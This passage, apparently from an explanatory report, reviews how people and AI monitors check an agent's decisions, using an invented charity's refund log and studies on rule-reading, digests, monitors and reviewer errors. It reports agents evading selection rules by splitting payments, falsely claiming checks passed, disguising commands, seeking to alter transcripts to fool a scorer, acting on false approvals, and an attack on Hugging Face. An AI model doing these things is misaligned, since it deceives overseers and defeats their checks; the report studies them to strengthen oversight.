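Han and Kim also examined 36 cases in which the client stated an exception indirectly. In these cases, the literal words of the rule led to one verdict and the intended meaning to another. The share of literal verdicts ranged from 43% to 92%, depending on the model and the language of the rule.

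The invented charity could have the same problem with clause 7. Suppose it added an exception for people who have asked the charity to send their own data, and a volunteer writes, "My new employer needs my training record by Monday." Read literally, that is not a request, so the agent should ask the manager before sending anything, but most people would take it as one. An agent that reads literally would send the manager needless questions, while one that infers intentions could send out personal data based only on a hint.

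The study measures consistency, not accuracy. No human labelled the cases, and Claude drafted all the materials, including the notes on which reading was intended. The judges were cheap models with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers ran for reference, did much better on the invented cases. It changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated forms in 3.5% of cases with Korean rules and in none with English rules. However, 9.5% of its verdicts were missing, mostly because its answers ran out of space, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of the other judges.

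### Why a consistent model can still disagree with others

When Han and Kim repeated the same request three times, five of the six models had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85 or more across the repeats. Repetition only shows how much a model's answers vary at random. If an agent always counts from delivery and a model always counts from the order, each will repeat its own verdict on decision 117 every time, and the two will always disagree.

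Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest agreement with themselves, at 0.97 and 0.95. But with Korean rules, Sonnet followed the literal reading in 78% of the indirect cases and Gemini in 50%, so they must have disagreed on at least 28% of those verdicts. Models can also differ in strictness. *SpecEval* (2025) scored answers against three companies' rules for their models, and found that one judge was almost always more lenient than average and another tended to be stricter.

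Stronger models also differ in how they interpret clauses. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three leading models of that year check answers against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Each pair agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the principles. But the researchers designed the cases to set two values against each other, so agreement on routine decisions should be higher.

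Later models did well on a rule that software could also check. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon judged 200 agent decisions. Their majority verdict matched the software's in 96% of the cases it settled, and in 85% of those where the agent had been close to undecided. The study had no human check and provides little evidence about clauses that need judgement.

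Models can agree on how to read a rule and still be wrong. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) reports agreement of 0.86 (Fleiss' kappa) among three models that classified passages of privacy policies, but warns that models from different providers probably share training data and may share mistakes. If all three of the charity's models counted from delivery, the manager might still have meant something else.

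### People disagree too

Human readers, the natural standard for these figures, don't always agree either. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, asked two legally trained readers whether passages from French court decisions applied a given article of the Civil Code without naming it. A reviewer has a similar task when working out which clause an uncited decision relied on. The readers agreed on 66.6% of 1,015 cases, with a kappa of 0.33. One said yes in 67% of cases and the other in 50%, so they differed in strictness, as models do.

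The researchers had chosen hard cases, keeping only those where an AI model had already answered yes. On 100 cases that the model had rejected, the same two readers agreed 98 times. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this pattern as a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of uncertain cases. The two readers had disagreed on a third of the hard cases, and those cases also accounted for two-thirds of the false positives from the best combination of models.

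*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel to the charity's log. Two people checked 30 recorded runs of an office agent against a written policy and agreed on 27 (kappa 0.52). After the two had settled their differences, the researchers compared the agreed verdicts with the majority verdicts of three language models. The models matched the people in 24 runs but found only one of the five violations that the people had identified. Five violations are too few for a reliable rate, but the result shows that models can match people's verdicts in 80% of runs and still miss most of the violations.

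On other rules, models' judgments came close to people's. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had people and a model judge whether chatbot replies showed particular kinds of undesirable behaviour. Agreement (kappa) was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the model. In *BabelSafe* (2026), people given a safety rule and a case agreed with a language model's labels 81.6% of the time, but only 72.6% of the time for replies designed to fall near the rule's boundary.

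It would therefore be unfair to require an agent and a reviewer to agree on every hard case. None of these studies gave people Han and Kim's four grammatical forms, so nobody knows yet whether human readers have trouble with the same negations and exceptions.

### What makes a clause checkable

*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) breaks policy documents into rules, with separate fields for whom each rule covers, its conditions and exceptions, what it requires, and what evidence could confirm compliance. Human annotators agreed fairly well on whether a rule could be tested (a kappa of 0.76), but less on whom it covered (0.63 on a related measure).

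If the manager meant delivery, she could replace clause 4 with this invented version:

> The agent may refund up to 100 euros if the buyer's request arrives no later than 30 days after the carrier's recorded delivery date. If there is no recorded date, the agent must ask the manager. For these refunds, clause 4 takes priority over clause 9.

Defining the starting date settles decision 117, which now complies on day 26. The second sentence states an exception for items that buyers collect in person. The third deals with a conflict between clauses 4 and 9 that the original text left open. Clause 9 forbids commitments that the charity can't undo, and the charity can't easily recover a refund once it is paid, so a broad reading of clause 9 could forbid every refund that clause 4 allows. Lawyers often resolve such conflicts by letting the specific rule prevail over the general one, but an agent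 might not apply that convention unless the text includes it.

Conflicts between rules can leave an agent with no clearly acceptable option. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested five OpenAI models and looked for cases in which their judges faulted all five answers. These made up 0.7% of cases where the five models had behaved alike, and 9.7% of cases where they had differed most. Some exposed direct contradictions between principles in the Model Spec.

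### What precision costs

The new clause 4 has 43 words. Twelve clauses of that length would total about 500 words, probably slightly more than worked best in OpenAI's early tests of its policy-reading model. The manager can still read that in a few minutes, but each new exception makes the text harder to approve with confidence. Another drawback is that, in Han and Kim's results, models disagreed more about rules with conditions and exceptions than about plain affirmative ones.

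Precise wording also fails on cases nobody foresaw. If an order arrives in two parcels a week apart, the new clause 4 doesn't settle which delivery counts. Hua and colleagues found a similar gap in an airline's policy for a simulated customer-service agent. A customer moved from business class to economy, which includes fewer free bags, and the policy did not cover bags already on the booking. Their software treated payment for the extra bags as required, while the models that labelled the run marked no violation.

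A rule's exact threshold can conflict with its purpose. The office agent's policy required it to change strategy after more than three identical requests, a rule meant for agents stuck in a loop. One agent reread a document several times while making a single edit. The software counted the requests and reported a violation. The human reviewers also found a violation, but the three models did not, presumably because the agent wasn't stuck.

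### Precise rules or broad principles

These failures are the main argument for broad principles. Clause 9 covers any commitment the charity cannot undo, including a contract that renews automatically, even if the manager has never heard of such contracts. A list of forbidden contracts would cover only those she had thought of. He et al. add that lawmakers sometimes choose open wording so that a law can adapt to an uncertain future, or to win support from people who would not agree on details.

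The argument for precise rules is that a broad principle leaves the important decision to whoever applies it. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 shut them in for their own safety and was still refusing to open the doors 16 simulated hours later. A robot could cite the first law as a reason either to keep the couple inside or to let them out.

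Broad standards work in legal systems partly because courts review decisions and follow earlier rulings. He et al. argue that vague rules are riskier for AI systems, which lack such institutions. An agent working overnight may apply its own reading of a clause many times before anyone checks its decisions.

The charity can write different clauses in different styles. Clause 4 covers frequent, similar decisions, so it can give exact dates and amounts. Clause 9 covers rare and varied situations, so a broad principle suits it better, with an instruction for the agent to ask whenever it is unsure. The manager could attach her ruling on each disputed case as an example, much as courts build up precedent. Examples helped somewhat in Han and Kim's experiment, raising agreement on negated English rules from 0.78 to 0.85.

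Before approving a clause, she could also give the same twenty cases to a colleague and to models from two providers, without showing any of them the others' answers. Some cases should be near the boundary, such as an order that arrived late, because readers may agree on all the easy cases even when the clause is ambiguous. If their verdicts differ, she can decide what she meant before the agent pays anyone.

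## How can a night's decisions be condensed without hiding the ones that matter?

Even if the invented charity's manager words her twelve clauses carefully, she still has to check each morning whether the agent applied them as she meant. Reading all 200 entries would take more than three hours, so she reads a digest. She will probably never see a decision that the digest leaves out.

### What a random sample can find

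Suppose four of the night's 200 decisions are wrong, and the manager reads 20 entries picked at random. The chance that all four wrong decisions are among the 180 she doesn't read is:

(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.65

She therefore has about a 35% chance of reading at least one of them. To raise that to 95%, she would have to read 105 entries, which leaves 95 unread:

(95 × 94 × 93 × 92) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.049

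At one minute per entry, that takes an hour and three quarters, and she has only about a 7% chance of having read all four wrong decisions. If just one decision is wrong, she needs to read 190 entries for a 95% chance of reading it. These figures optimistically assume that she recognises a wrong decision when she reads one.

Random samples work better for faults that recur. If the agent makes four errors every night, a manager who reads 20 random entries a night has about a 95% chance of reading at least one error within a week. If she does this for 30 nights and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 0.5%, or one decision a night. She couldn't draw that conclusion from entries chosen because they looked unusual.

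But even one email that discloses personal data does harm, and its entry would probably be among the 180 unread ones, so the digest has to select which entries to show.

### Rules for choosing entries

| Rule | Would it show decision 117? (invented) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Show acts that nobody can undo | Yes, because the payment has left the account | Covers most of the log, since payments and sent emails are hard to reverse |
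| Show the first use of each clause after the manager approves or amends it | Only if no earlier refund had cited this version of clause 4 | Misses errors that first appear on the fiftieth use |
| Show decisions where clauses conflict | Only if the agent or a monitor notices that clause 9 might forbid refunds | The agent may record only the clause that supports its choice |
| Show decisions with no clause | No, since the agent cited clause 4 | An agent that must cite something can pick a clause that barely fits |
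| Show decisions made with low confidence | Not if the agent overlooked the second reading | Some models are as confident when wrong as when right |
| Add a random sample | One time in ten, if the sample is 20 of 200 | Misses most rare errors |

Software can apply some of these rules without relying on the agent's judgement. It can check the tool call for whether money left the account, and it can count earlier citations of a clause. Rules about conflicts and confidence are harder to apply because they depend on what the agent notices and reports.

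Stated confidence is more informative for some models than for others. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models reviewed another model's recommendations and rated their own confidence from 0 to 100. The confidence of qwen3-next-80b averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. For gemma-3-27b, the averages were 75.6 and 91.3. The charity could use low confidence to select decisions for review only after testing its own model on decisions with known answers.

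Software could also select every decision for which the agent and a model that annotates the decisions in the morning record different verdicts or different readings of a clause. Decision 117 would then be in the digest if the annotating model counted from the order.

An agent that learns the selection rules could also evade them, for example by splitting a large payment into two small ones or always reporting high confidence. It can't plan around a random sample that other software draws after the night's log is complete, which is a reason to keep the sample even though it finds so few errors.

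### A digest whose totals match the log

This is an invented digest for the night of decision 117. Software counts each decision once, under the first rule in the table that applies to it.

| Reason | In the log | Shown | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held for the manager | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| No clause found | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Clauses in conflict, or two readings of one clause | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cannot be undone, and either over 75 euros or legally binding | 5 | 5 | 0 |
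| First use of a clause in this version of the text | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Low confidence | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| All other decisions, sampled at random | 175 | 10 | 165 |
| **Total** | **200** | **35** | **165** |

The digest also gives totals by action. The agent paid 46 refunds, refused 9, made 12 purchases, sent 96 emails, held 7 decisions for the manager and took no action in 30 cases, which again adds up to 200. If the two totals differed, the manager would know that the software had dropped or double-counted a decision. She would still need the bank statement to find a payment that never entered the log.

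The table shows why the rule about irreversible acts needs a threshold. Without one, it would select all 154 payments and sent emails.

The item for decision 117, which falls in the third row, could read:

> **117.** The agent refunded 90 euros under clause 4, version 3. The request came 31 days after the order and 26 days after delivery. The charity can't easily recover the money. Do the 30 days in clause 4 run from the order or from delivery?

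The manager can answer that question without opening the log, and the entry number lets her check the dates if she doubts them.

The digest should describe the 165 decisions at the bottom as "not shown and not checked by a person." Calling them "routine" or "compliant" would state a judgment that nobody had made. If two of the night's four wrong decisions were among the 175 in the last row, the random sample of ten would include at least one of them only 11% of the time.

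### How well models find the decisions that matter

Fixed rules can't recognise every consequential decision, so the charity might have a separate model, called a monitor, read the whole log of decisions and pick out the ones that matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that measures how well monitors do this in software engineering. It has three subsets of 100 examples each, and all scores run from 0 to 1.

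| Subset | What the monitor has to find | How the researchers scored it |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Behaviour in a program that its description leaves open, after the researchers deleted 484 requirements from the descriptions | *Semantic F1* balances the share of reported gaps that are real against the share of real gaps reported. *Localization F1* does the same for pointing to the right code. *Question Quality* rates whether the monitor's question to the user would settle a gap it found. |
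| SilentSwap | Five places per program where the researchers changed the behaviour so that it contradicts the description but still passes the existing tests | *Localization Score* measures overlap with the changed lines. *Localization Correctness* is 1 for five correct locations, 0.5 for three or four, and otherwise 0. *Change Correctness* is 1 for five correct explanations, 0.5 for four, and otherwise 0. |
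| FeedbackTrace | The decision in a real coding session that the user later objected to | *Verification Point Alignment* is 1 if the monitor reports the same decision, effect and question for the user, 0.5 for a partial match, and otherwise 0. *Evidence Support Score* is 1 if the cited evidence proves the point by itself, 0.5 if it only helps, and otherwise 0. *Evidence Hit Rate* is the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence. |

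The charity could face all three problems. The missing starting date in clause 4 is a gap like those in SpecGAP. An agent that followed its own rule while the monthly totals stayed normal would resemble a SilentSwap program. FeedbackTrace is the closest to writing a digest, because the monitor has to pick out one decision from a long record before anybody has complained. In one example, the agent deletes saved data that the user wanted to keep while cleaning up after a session.

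Sun and colleagues also tested a way of arranging the record, which they call the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Ordinary software builds the graph without calling a language model:

1. It cuts the record into pieces of evidence. Each piece is either a paragraph the agent wrote or a tool call together with its result.
2. It groups the pieces into behaviours, each of which links a user's demand to the agent's actions and its response.
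3. It groups the behaviours by task and records which task came first and which refers back to another.

The monitor then reads this arrangement instead of the chronological record. For the charity, the graph would put a buyer's email, the refund and the agent's reply side by side, even if forty other decisions came between them.

The table gives the FeedbackTrace results for all eight monitors, first with the plain record and then with the graph.

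| Monitor | Evidence Hit Rate, plain → graph | Verification Point Alignment, plain → graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.53 → 0.57 | 0.46 → 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.54 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.38 → 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.54 → 0.60 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.34 → 0.37 | 0.26 → 0.28 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
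| GLM-5.3 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.44 → 0.52 |

The graph raised every monitor's hit rate, but the best two still cited none of the right evidence in 39 of 100 sessions. Explaining the decision was harder than finding the evidence. Sun and colleagues examined three monitors more closely and found that, even with the graph, they failed to describe the decision fully in 55 to 59 of the 100 sessions according to one AI judge, and in 65 or 66 according to another. In every one of those failures, the monitor had already received the relevant evidence, so giving it more of the log would not have helped.

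The test was also easier than the charity's task in one respect. The monitors were told that every session contained a decision worth raising, so they only had to choose which one. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues mixed 50 such sessions with 50 that contained none. With the graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions with a decision worth raising and 16% of those without. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%, so it barely distinguished between the two kinds of session.

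These rates apply to whole sessions, but they give a rough idea of what the charity could expect. If they held for single decisions, GLM-5.3 would flag about two of the four wrong decisions and 31 of the 196 correct ones. A random sample of the same size would contain 0.7 wrong decisions on average, about a third as many. GPT-5.6 Luna would flag nearly all four wrong decisions but also 165 correct ones, too many for a useful digest.

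Monitors did worse on longer sessions. With the plain record, the average hit rate across three monitors was 0.67 for the shortest third of sessions and 0.42 for the longest third. Adding the graph raised the hit rate by 0.11 in the longest sessions. The charity might therefore get better results by giving a monitor one order at a time instead of the whole night's log.

Several things limit these results. Sun and colleagues ran all the models with reasoning switched off or set low, so the same models might do better with more computation. FeedbackTrace contains only decisions that a user noticed and disliked, but the manager also needs to hear about errors that nobody would notice. All the examples come from programming.

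The researchers also connected the graph to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and gave it five research tasks, running each once with the added review and once without. In one task, Codex without the review reported that all four of its checks of an outside service had passed. The checks had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. With the review, Codex discovered this and withdrew the claim. One pair of runs per task is only an illustration, but it shows that a digest can mislead readers even when it gives an accurate count, such as "four of four checks passed."

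### What a detailed account does to a monitor

A monitor for the charity's log could read the agent's own account of each decision as well as the facts. Chen and colleagues tested how such accounts affect a reviewing model. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a user's criteria or broke exactly one. When it broke one, the restaurant reviews that revealed the fault were always visible. The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews fixed and varied the assistant's account of its work, from no account to a long one in which the assistant claimed to have double-checked the criterion at issue.

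Across 4,551 judgments, the models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail, but they rejected more correct ones when given a confident, detailed account. When the reviews did not say which restaurant they described, the models rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no account and 60% with the most detailed one. For qwen3-next-80b, the share rose from 58% to 96%. For two Claude models, it rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

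Chen and colleagues explain this with signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's sensitivity from its criterion. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer distinguishes good work from bad, and the criterion is how much suspicion it needs before it rejects something. The detailed accounts lowered the criterion but left sensitivity about the same. An accuracy score combines the two, so it would have made the reviewers look less able when they had only become quicker to reject work.

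If the charity's monitor performed like the average model in this test, detailed accounts would add about 41 false flags to each night's digest. The monitor would also catch one additional error every two or three weeks.

Labeling each review with the name of its restaurant cut the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by about two thirds. Without labels, about 60% of the stated reasons for wrong rejections were that the model couldn't tell which restaurant a review described, and labels eliminated that reason. In three of the five models, the remaining wrong rejections still increased with more detailed accounts. For the charity, this suggests putting the order number beside every date and amount, and giving the monitor the facts without the agent's account of how carefully it checked them.

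The finding that errors are still caught may not apply to a real log, because Chen and colleagues tested only faults that were in plain view. In UK AISI's test with GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, a monitor that read the agent's full reasoning missed more violations than one that read only its actions. The charity can't assume that extra text will make its monitor only more suspicious or only more trusting. It would have to insert known errors into old logs and count both misses and false alarms.

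### Summaries that the agent writes for itself

The agent may also condense its record during the night. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent works for long enough, its software has it write a summary, deletes most of the earlier history and lets it continue from the summary. Often no person reads the summary. An error in it can affect every later decision, and would also appear in a digest written for the manager from the agent's summaries.

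Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, checked summaries for statements about permissions that the record does not support. The tasks involved updating records, publishing reports and changing code, and each came with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. On new tasks, unsupported restrictions appeared in 1.2% of the summaries from one small open-weight model and 2.4% from another. Unsupported approvals appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. These are probably underestimates, because two AI readers checked only summaries that a simple program had already flagged.

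Chu then tested whether the false restrictions changed what the agent did next. The test was planned in advance and used 37 summaries that each contained one. The agent continued four times from each original summary and four times from a copy in which neutral filler replaced the false sentence. It asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original and 119 of 148 with the filler. This difference could easily arise by chance (p = 0.58), so the test gave no good evidence that the false restrictions changed the agent's behavior.

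A follow-up on new cases found a difference, with 121 of 156 runs against 106 (p = 0.027). The difference came mostly from one model and depended on a few task types, and Chu does not count it as a replication. Many of the false restrictions had appeared after the agent asked to act on the wrong document and was refused. Deleting the sentence did not give the agent the name of the right document, which may be why it kept asking. When Chu replaced the sentence with the true permission, requests in the planned test fell to 43 of 148 runs.

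False approvals were rarer but look more dangerous. In one case, a person approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval. Across two sets of runs, agents took unauthorized actions in 24 of 120 runs with the original summaries and 7 of 120 with filler. Agents that kept their full history took none. Chu combined these sets after seeing the results, and every case that improved came from a single model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48.

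The same could happen with the charity's clause 7. Suppose the manager agrees at 6 p.m. that the agent may send a volunteer's file to a training provider, then withdraws her approval at 8 p.m. If the agent's 1 a.m. summary keeps only the first message, the agent may send the file at 3 a.m. and log "clause 7, manager agreed". Software that builds the digest should therefore take each approval from the system where the manager gave it. The log should also keep every summary as a separate entry, so that someone can trace where a false approval came from.

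Adding a correct list of permissions may not be enough to counter a false approval in a summary. When Chu planted a false approval in the summaries, the agent took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Replacing the false sentence with filler cut that to 1 run, but keeping the sentence and adding the true permissions cut it only to 42. Rewriting false restrictions also raised violations of other rules from 8 to 18 of 148 runs in the planned test.

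Chu replaced a vague sentence in the agent's instructions, "Some actions need approval," with one that required approval only when the rules or the user's request called for it. On new tasks, the share of summaries with false restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while agents asked for the approvals they did need about as often as before. The charity could make the same change only if its text names every action that needs approval.

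All the main tests used small models and artificial tasks, and a human reader agreed only modestly with the AI readers' labels. Chu cites some evidence from larger systems. OpenAI reported that summaries written during the training of two models contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data, at rates of 2.15% and 0.27%.

### Reading the record of a large incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to work out from the records what the agents had done and why. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the researchers' method.

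The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a message board they were not supposed to have. This was too much for the researchers to read, so they left most of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of model time.

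The AI readers sorted the messages into categories, but they were so poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scoring program from attempts to tamper with logs that the researchers merged the two. For a narrower question, the researchers took a random sample of 30 agents and found that 9 had worked on tasks that came, directly or through others, from one coordinating agent. That result is compatible with a true share of about 17% to 48%, which is enough to show that the coordinator mattered.

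Using these methods, the researchers found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, roughly 700 of them joined the attack, and many recognised that it was outside their task. They also worked out the order of the main events. The resulting report is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Other matters stayed open:

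- The records did not capture all of the agents' communication.
- The researchers had to reconstruct the times of messages, with some possible error.
- They could not explain why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.
- In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their commands, so the record showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases the researchers found were small.

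The investigators also mistook "PHASEONE" for a stage of the agents' project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. An AI reader that made the same mistake could have repeated it across thousands of messages, and a person who saw only the resulting summary would have had no reason to doubt it.

The researchers knew an attack had occurred and had seven specific questions to answer. The charity's manager has a far smaller log, but she usually has no reason to suspect any particular decision, so she can't tell her monitor what to look for. OpenAI also decided which period the researchers could examine and could remove confidential information from their report, although they state that it disclosed any important removals.

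The incident also shows why the agent should not help choose what goes into the digest. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts. These agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts and disqualify them. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents wanted to deceive that scorer, not a person, but a monitor that picks digest entries is also an automated reader. The charity's monitor should therefore compare the log with records the agent cannot change, such as the bank statement, before it selects anything.

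## Can a person find the errors by reading the log?

The invented charity's manager could read the log entry for decision 117, see that the 26 days since delivery are within the limit, and overlook the 31 days since the order. In experiments where people check agents' work, many reviewers miss errors like this, often while feeling sure of their verdict.

### What people miss in an ordinary record

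*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of twelve people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser for its user. It displays its plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Even so, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent had added three items to the cart, according to the log, but the cart held only two of them. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six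 participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent hadn't used the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

In the aquarium errors, as in decision 117, the agent filled a gap with a plausible assumption and carried on. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and some relaxed their standards as they went. One participant decided that five recipes were good enough after noticing that the agent had failed to find the sixth.

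*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 36 people were each given six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions. In one task, the code should have subtracted refunds from a member's total charges, but it ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

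The table shows how far participants got in the 71 cases with a hidden error and a recorded outcome.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |
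| Fixed the error | 28 |

Participants left 43 errors in place, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. In 29 of the 43, they never tested a specific requirement. If the manager confirms that clause 4 of the approved text covers refunds, she too has made only a general check. She would test a specific requirement by counting the days from both dates.

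Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on cases where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of the extra time may have gone into the repair. Beginning programmers fixed 17% of the errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but people with more experience of agents did no better than others. These rates depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75% in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

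### Three ways to present the same record

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand for their second study. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also always open the full record.

| Summary | What it contains | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on all answers | Average time |
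|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A short justification of the answer, with links to marked screenshots | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of what the answer must satisfy, and the assumptions the agent made | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The differences are uncertain because the samples are small. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. Each summary also came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect easier questions.

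Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart shows little else. Others found the mere presence of evidence reassuring. One accepted a wrong answer because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of." Participants praised the list of assumptions in the specification, and one liked that it showed what the agent had failed to find. But several found it hard to relate the checklist to what the agent had done, and they went back to the full record more often than with the other summaries.

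### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

The final study tested an interface that linked the checklist and the assumptions to the full record. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual results:

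g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / s

M₁ is the average with the new interface, M₀ is the average with the ordinary record, s is the standard deviation, and J is a correction for small samples. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new interface and 270.8 with the ordinary record. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds and J was 0.97, so g = 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7, or about −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

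| Measure | Ordinary record | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence in the verdict when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants gave two more correct verdicts out of 48 with the new interface than with the ordinary record. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. They improved only on the correct answers, rejecting two with the ordinary record and none with the new interface.

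With only twelve participants, the intervals are wide. The time saving could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study found no clear improvement but doesn't rule one out. Reliably detecting an effect as small as 0.18 would take more than 200 people under standard assumptions. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero, and with several comparisons, one could look convincing by chance. Small studies like these are good for finding the kinds of mistake people make, but they can't show how often the charity's manager would make them.

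The checklist relied on the agent's own account of which requirements it had met, which matters for a clause-citing log. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick beside it. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

### What a clause beside a decision might do

A clause citation, like the checklist, gives the manager a standard to apply, so she knows to compare the amount with 100 euros and the days with 30. But it can also suggest, as the tick can, that someone has already made the comparison. An entry that reads "Clause 4, 26 days since delivery, limit 30" looks complete, and she may see no reason to check it. This is an inference from the three studies, in which nobody judged an agent's decisions against numbered rules. The citations in the second study pointed to screenshots.

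This danger is called automation bias, which *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) defines as the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Both can lead to overreliance. A manager who expects the agent to be right will find 26 days more persuasive than 31 days.

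In the first of two experiments, people without specialist knowledge answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which gave no overall advantage but improved accuracy when the model was wrong. In the second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them even when they were wrong, so looking things up does not reliably prevent overreliance.

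The first result suggests that the charity's digest should give the case for and against a doubtful decision. The benefit might not carry over to such decisions, because the experiment used factual questions with a known answer.

Whether a citation helps probably also depends on how much work checking takes. A 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, found that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make checking easy. Clause 4 is easy to check once its starting date is clear, because the manager can subtract two dates in seconds. Clause 9 is harder to check because she may have to read a whole correspondence, and she may be tempted to accept the sentence "Clause 9 considered, no commitment made" without doing so.

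### How developers check agents' work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use software agents. The developers discussed reviewing finished work more than any other kind of oversight, and they rarely watched an agent while it ran. Before the agent started work, they also wrote standing instructions, listed forbidden actions, agreed plans with the agent and divided large tasks into small ones. One developer called the file of standing instructions "the most important asset" and revised it constantly.

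When they reviewed the results, many relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
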